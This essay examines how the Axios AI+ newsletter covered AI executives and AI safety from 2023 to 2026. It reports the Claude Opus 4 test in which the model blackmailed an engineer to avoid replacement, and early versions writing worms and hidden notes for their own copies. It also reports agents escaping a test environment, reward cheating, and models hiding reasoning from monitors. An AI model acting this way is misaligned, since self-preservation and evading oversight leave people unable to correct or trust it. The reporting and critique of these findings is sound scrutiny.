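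Axios interviewed Demis Hassabis at least three times between February 2025 and May 2026, while he was Google DeepMind's chief executive. In Paris in February 2025, he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. At the AI+ Summit that December, he told Mike Allen that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or outdo people, was on the horizon but "definitely not there now". In May 2026 he said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that it could arrive in four years or sooner, and described AI agents as a "practice run" for it. Koray Kavukcuoglu has since taken over the lab, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*.

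These interviews are useful as a dated record of what one of the field's most important figures expected. They are less useful for learning what Google DeepMind was doing, since it is easy to warn about a race while competing in it. Axios sometimes presents such forecasts as its own statements. Its headline for the December interview, *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (Axios, 2025), did not indicate that the first half was the opinion of a man whose company was building the technology.

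### Meta

Heath's interview with Nick Clegg, which led AI+ on July 19, 2023 (Axios, 2023), shows that an interview with an executive can be critical. Meta was letting businesses use its Llama 2 model for free. Heath opened by telling readers that Clegg wanted them to be impressed by the model, "but not so impressed that you worry" about its misuse. Before quoting Clegg, Heath warned that Meta's rules for users would be hard to enforce and that government experts feared free, adaptable models could speed up the creation of engineered bioweapons.

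Clegg replied that Llama was "just a textual predictive pattern recognition system". He said tests with requests about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had found only "very marginal" problems, which Meta could easily fix. Clegg had a stake in the answer, but Heath did not name the government experts, give their evidence or say which models they had in mind. The item also mistakenly attributed the definition of open source to the "Open Standards Initiative" instead of the Open Source Initiative.

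Clegg had also said that Meta was not trying to build "all-singing, all-dancing" artificial general intelligence. Meta's ambitions were very different by October 22, 2025, when AI+ reported exclusively that the company was cutting about 600 jobs in what it now called its superintelligence lab (Axios, 2025). The report was based on an internal memo from Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, who told staff that he was confident in Meta's path toward superintelligence.

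The cuts affected Meta's older research group, product teams and infrastructure staff, but not a new unit called TBD Lab, which was still hiring. Axios reported that Mark Zuckerberg had worried for months that the older teams were not producing breakthroughs. But the explanation for the cuts came from Wang, who wrote in an internal memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision and that each person would be "more load-bearing". Axios quoted none of the people losing their jobs, and reported that Meta expected most of them to find other jobs at the company. Internal memos can be news and still read much like press releases, because executives write them knowing they may leak.

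### Executives and insiders

Unnamed insiders gave Axios information it could not have learned from an interview, such as the Pentagon's threat and the reasons for the June shutdown. They were also the source of its clearest error, the $70 billion figure. Readers had no way to judge those sources, and the error came to light only because OpenAI gave investors a different number. Clegg spoke under his own name, and anyone can compare his statements with what Meta did next.

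That is an advantage only if somebody makes the comparison. At the first AI+ Summit, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, told Fried that the company's researchers had spent 80% of their time on "alignment", by which he meant making Llama responsible. AI+ printed the figure, which would be remarkable if true, the next day, November 9, 2023 (Axios, 2023), without asking which researchers he meant or what counted as alignment work. The critics in that item objected to AI in news and entertainment, and none addressed his claim.

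Critics of access journalism often say that reporters go easy on powerful people to keep talking to them. The best evidence for this in AI+ is a short item from March 5, 2026, based on an "exclusive" that OpenAI gave Axios about a framework for measuring how ChatGPT affects learning. Axios wrote that the framework "provides the infrastructure to measure just that". The item included no outside expert and did not mention that OpenAI would be measuring the effects of a product it sells to students.

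Other items were more critical of OpenAI and the AI industry. Three weeks later, AI+ (Axios, 2026) treated OpenAI's closure of its Sora video app as a retreat, calling such products unprofitable and a source of legal and reputational risk. The October 2025 issue with the Meta memo led with OpenAI's new web browser and warned that it put more personal data in one place, whatever settings people chose. The strongest example is the lead item of June 2, 2025 (Axios, 2025), published less than five months after the agreement with OpenAI. In it, AI+ accused AI companies of dismantling the web with no plan to replace it, and doubted that deals like Axios's own could make up for publishers' lost traffic. AI+ disclosed the agreement at the end of the item.

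On this evidence the charge is too broad. Fried, Heath and their colleagues often criticized companies whose executives they were interviewing, and in May 2025 they pressed Anthropic's leaders about troubling test results at the company's own conference. In most of the soft items, one party supplied the story and Axios added little. That party can be an anonymous official as well as a company offering an exclusive. The two accounts of the June shutdown differ mainly in whose sources come first.

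## How the newsletter has presented AI safety and risk

AI+ has covered the dangers of AI since its first week, when Heath raised the threat of bioweapons before quoting Meta's Nick Clegg on Llama 2. Its tone has since changed on the risk that people might lose control of AI altogether. An unsigned lead item in May 2024 treated it as far-fetched, but by late 2026 Axios was reporting that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic seriously feared it.

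### "Doomers have lost the AI fight"

The lead item in AI+ on May 16 (Axios, 2024) appeared the week Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI. It described him as the last influential leader there known to question Sam Altman's push to release AI quickly, and it divided the wider argument over AI into three camps. Doomers feared that an AI might escape human control and enslave or destroy humanity. Ethicists worried about AI that fools people, spreads lies and entrenches discrimination. Accelerationists thought AI's benefits were so great that slowing it down would be a crime, and they now controlled much of the industry's money and direction.

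The item has no byline in the newsletter or on the website, where it appeared as Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024). Fried wrote the greeting, and Megan Morrone and Scott Rosenberg edited the issue, which was unusually short at 940 words. The website version links to a column from that February, Axios' *AI's doom or boom* (2024), in which Rosenberg observed that both sides of the debate think AI is immensely powerful, and called this a "self-serving view" because it makes their own work so important. The May item is similarly skeptical, but that is not enough evidence to attribute it to him. The missing byline matters more than usual because the item makes an argument and quotes no named person in support of it.

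News over the next few days supported the part of the argument about who held power in the industry. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* reported the end of the "superalignment" team, which Sutskever and Jan Leike had led and which worked to keep AI much smarter than people from turning against them. Leike also left, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI had not given the work enough computing power. Altman agreed that there was "a lot more to do", and Greg Brockman wrote that the company was willing to delay releases for safety. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. Google and Meta had made similar changes, and critics told Axios that safety work needs a dedicated team to get resources and a say in decisions. Axios concluded that people who wanted to slow down were "in retreat across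 the AI industry".

A follow-up, Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, said the departures might point to a larger divide inside OpenAI but were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" over the company's speed. That guess now looks wrong. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described calls for restraint from the people with "the strongest incentives to keep the race going". Even so, the same article quoted the politician Alex Bores on OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, for the technology site Gizmodo, noted that both companies had continued to train more powerful systems. The accelerationists were in charge in 2024, as Axios wrote, and they have kept much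 of their advantage, though the people it called doomers had not lost for good.

Axios's argument about the danger itself was weaker. It wrote that doomer scenarios looked "increasingly far-fetched" as the public got used to the "limits and frustrations" of the tools then available. But the doomers were worried about future systems, and a chatbot's mistakes in 2024 are little evidence about those. The item did concede, "If you take this danger seriously, well, it could still happen!", but the tone makes this easy to dismiss. Axios was much surer of the ethicists' case. It wrote that the dangers they had warned of had "grown, not shrunk" since the launch of ChatGPT, though it gave no figures.

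Judging AI risk from the public's experience of AI looks less sound now. In September 2026, Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026), another "Behind the Curtain" column, reported that most people still found AI only modestly useful, while many of those building it worried that it could destroy humanity. Two months later, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that fears of an impending AI catastrophe were "higher than ever".

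Events in 2026 are better evidence of risk than people's fears are. Wright describes how OpenAI's internal agents escaped from a closed test environment, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI systems have now slipped out of their developers' control in a limited way, which the May 2024 item gave readers little reason to expect. The incident came nowhere near destroying humanity, and nobody has shown that AI will do so.

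### "Anthropic's new model has a dark side"

A year after leaving OpenAI, Leike was running safety work at Anthropic, and Axios pressed him about the company's test results. The lead item on May 23, 2025 was about Claude Opus 4, which Axios said had shown an ability to "scheme, deceive and attempt to blackmail humans when faced with shutdown". Most of the evidence came from the system card, a 120-page report Anthropic published with the model. The item put the alarming findings first, and its "Yes, but" only added another worry, that even the companies building these systems can't fully explain how they work.

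For the blackmail test, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values.

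Axios told readers that the emails were fictional, but not that Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. In settings with more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, but Axios wrote that the model had blackmailed the engineer "after more subtle efforts failed". The website version, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, has a milder headline and describes the model as starting "with less drastic efforts". Anthropic's system card describes no such sequence in the test, so AI+ readers would have got a more dramatic picture than the one it reports.

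Axios also cut short a quotation from Apollo Research, an outside firm that had tested an early version of the model and found it trying to write self-spreading computer worms and leaving hidden notes for later copies of itself. Axios left out the end of the sentence, where Apollo said these attempts "would likely not have been effective in practice". In most of its tests, Apollo had also told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic attributed the results largely to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it later reduced. It didn't have results from Apollo's tests on the finished model, so it based its reassurance on this point on its own tests.

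Axios left out some details that would have made the model look worse. It omitted the 84% figure, which is more alarming than the word it used, "repeatedly". It also omitted what Anthropic called the "most concerning issues" in its testing. Early versions would obey clearly harmful instructions, such as to shop for fentanyl or weapons-grade nuclear material, or to plan terrorist attacks. This is less dramatic than blackmail, but more relevant to how someone might misuse a real product. Anthropic mostly fixed the problem before the release and traced part of it to a training dataset it had left out by mistake.

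Anthropic concluded overall that the findings did not amount to "a major new risk". Extreme actions were rare and hard to provoke in the final model, although more common than in its predecessors. AI+ conveyed this mainly through an assurance from Leike, who thought Anthropic had "ended up in a really good spot". Readers had good reason to discount his view because he worked there. A description of the test's design would have helped them judge the findings for themselves.

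Other outlets included this context. Quartz quoted Anthropic's sentence about the lack of other options. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* mentioned the model's preference for ethical means. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" but still concluded that a model with survival-like goals and no ethical options was capable of "unethical strategic reasoning". AI+ could have added the context to its 1,165-word issue in one sentence.

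In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, published in Fortune's newsletter Eye on AI, Goldman (2025) worried that the backlash against Anthropic from such headlines might lead its rivals to disclose less about their own testing. OpenAI had already released one model, GPT-4.1, without a system card, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Both happened before the blackmail headlines, so companies were already reluctant to disclose before that coverage. *Claude 4 You*, by thezvi, quotes a comparison by David Manheim that supports her concern. If only one car company tracked how many people its cars killed or injured, it would look "monstrously unsafe", but it would also have the clearest incentive to bring the number down.

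Goldman argued against hiding the findings because researchers, governments and policymakers need them to keep the public safe, and because concealing them would breed mistrust. Axios was right to lead AI+ with the results. Anthropic itself reported that the model attempted blackmail more often than earlier models did, and Amodei said in a separate session that once models can threaten humanity, testing alone won't be enough to show that they are safe. But Axios should also have explained how Anthropic produced the results.

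### Researchers against their employers

In the lead story of Fried and Mills's October 2, 2026 issue, Maria Curi returned to the question of who runs the industry and gave a very different answer from the one in 2024. She wrote that a "small cadre" of elite researchers was challenging executives and shaping policy at OpenAI and other companies. They could do this because people with their skills are extremely scarce, and the companies had paid some of them hundreds of millions of dollars to join or stay.

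Curi's examples were mostly about politics. Some researchers had publicly attacked a pro-AI political group that Brockman was funding, and he had dropped plans to give it $25 million more. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees told Axios that they had helped bring about the change. An OpenAI spokesperson, the only person quoted, replied that the company's positions came from seeing how quickly its own technology was advancing. Under "Reality check", Curi acknowledged that executives had also been responding to a political backlash. Her evidence shows that OpenAI moved toward what its researchers wanted, but not how much they influenced it.

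She concluded that some researchers had become "nearly as influential" in the debate as Altman or Amodei. That seems too strong, since OpenAI had fired three employees the day before for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Curi herself read this as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. The story also leaves out most of what the researchers were afraid of. It refers to a "safety crisis" without describing one, and it reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices but doesn't say what was wrong with them. Like the 2024 item, it covers the factions much better than the danger they disagree about.

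Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, supplied more of the substance on November 24. She reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. She gave two technical reasons:

- Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns a reward for passing tests. More capable models get better at cheating for the reward, including by bypassing safeguards.
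- Researchers have monitored models by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. According to her sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning, or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people checking it.

Mills had more than two dozen sources, a large number for a story of this kind, but she named none of them and quoted only one at any length. People who criticize their employers have an obvious reason to stay anonymous, but readers can't tell how many of the sources worked at either company, how many had seen the models, or what share of the staff "many employees" represents. The article also doesn't identify a particular model or test behind the claim about hidden reasoning.

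But some of the concern was on the record. Mills quoted a post in which Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Wright identified him as Evan Hubinger and also quoted Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who warned that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". Selsam thought models were becoming too good at recognizing when someone was watching them. These statements don't confirm what Mills's sources told her about specific models, but they suggest that the worry extends beyond a few disgruntled employees.

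Mills's full article included replies from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the version that led Allen's issue of Axios AM that morning left them out. The omission mattered because the story ended with the idea that companies might keep their strongest models in-house, which Anthropic's spokesperson had answered directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

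Right below it, VandeHei and Allen's "Behind the Curtain" column cited Axios's reporting on "two dozen researchers inside these companies", whereas Mills had described sources both inside and outside the companies. The column advised readers, "Just believe them". In February 2024, the same column had carried Rosenberg's remark about self-serving views of AI's power. Wright wrote that some researchers believed humanity would always be able to outsmart AI. Mills had reported that some insiders held the much more modest belief that the control problem was fixable.

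### Has risk moved to the top?

AI+ varied the prominence it gave risk from issue to issue, rather than moving it steadily from the "Yes, but" line in 2023 to the lead by 2026. Heath's Llama 2 story was a lead item, and so was the May 2024 piece that played down the danger. In February 2026, Axios reported Anthropic's softened safety policy in the greeting rather than the lead. Six days after Curi's story on the rebellious researchers, the lead was an interview about living longer.

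Another 2026 issue, published during Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI, led with the public backlash against AI but treated it largely as a problem for investors. Morgan Stanley analysts called the backlash a "binding constraint" on growth, especially of data centers. Under "Reality check", Axios added that AI was bound to be a central part of American life, and that 59% of people worldwide expected it to do more good than harm, up from 55% a year earlier. That June, an article on the Axios site, *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026), reported that several technology leaders had softened their warnings about job losses as rumors spread that OpenAI and Anthropic would soon go public.

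The clearer change is in the source of the most serious warnings, which came from unnamed government experts in July 2023, Anthropic's own tests in 2025 and the companies' employees in 2026. Axios may simply have followed events, since the companies had far more to report by then.

No published critic or content analysis appears to have examined how AI+ frames risk. Critics of AI journalism more broadly accuse it of both alarmism and deference to the industry. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who argues that stories about extinction distract from present harms such as discrimination and AI's energy and water use. It also cites several studies that found the industry, rather than its critics, tends to lead the coverage. Heath, then at Axios, told Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when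 covering the AI panic* that it "in no way surprises" him that negative scenarios get more clicks.

AI+ is open to both criticisms because its most frightening stories now come from inside the industry. In 2024 it treated the ethicists' concerns as better founded, but the ethicists do not appear in its lead items on Claude Opus 4 and the researchers' revolt. Rosenberg's point about self-interest still applies to executives who describe their products as almost too powerful to control. It fits Mills's sources less well, because those who work at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing against releasing models that their employers hope to sell.
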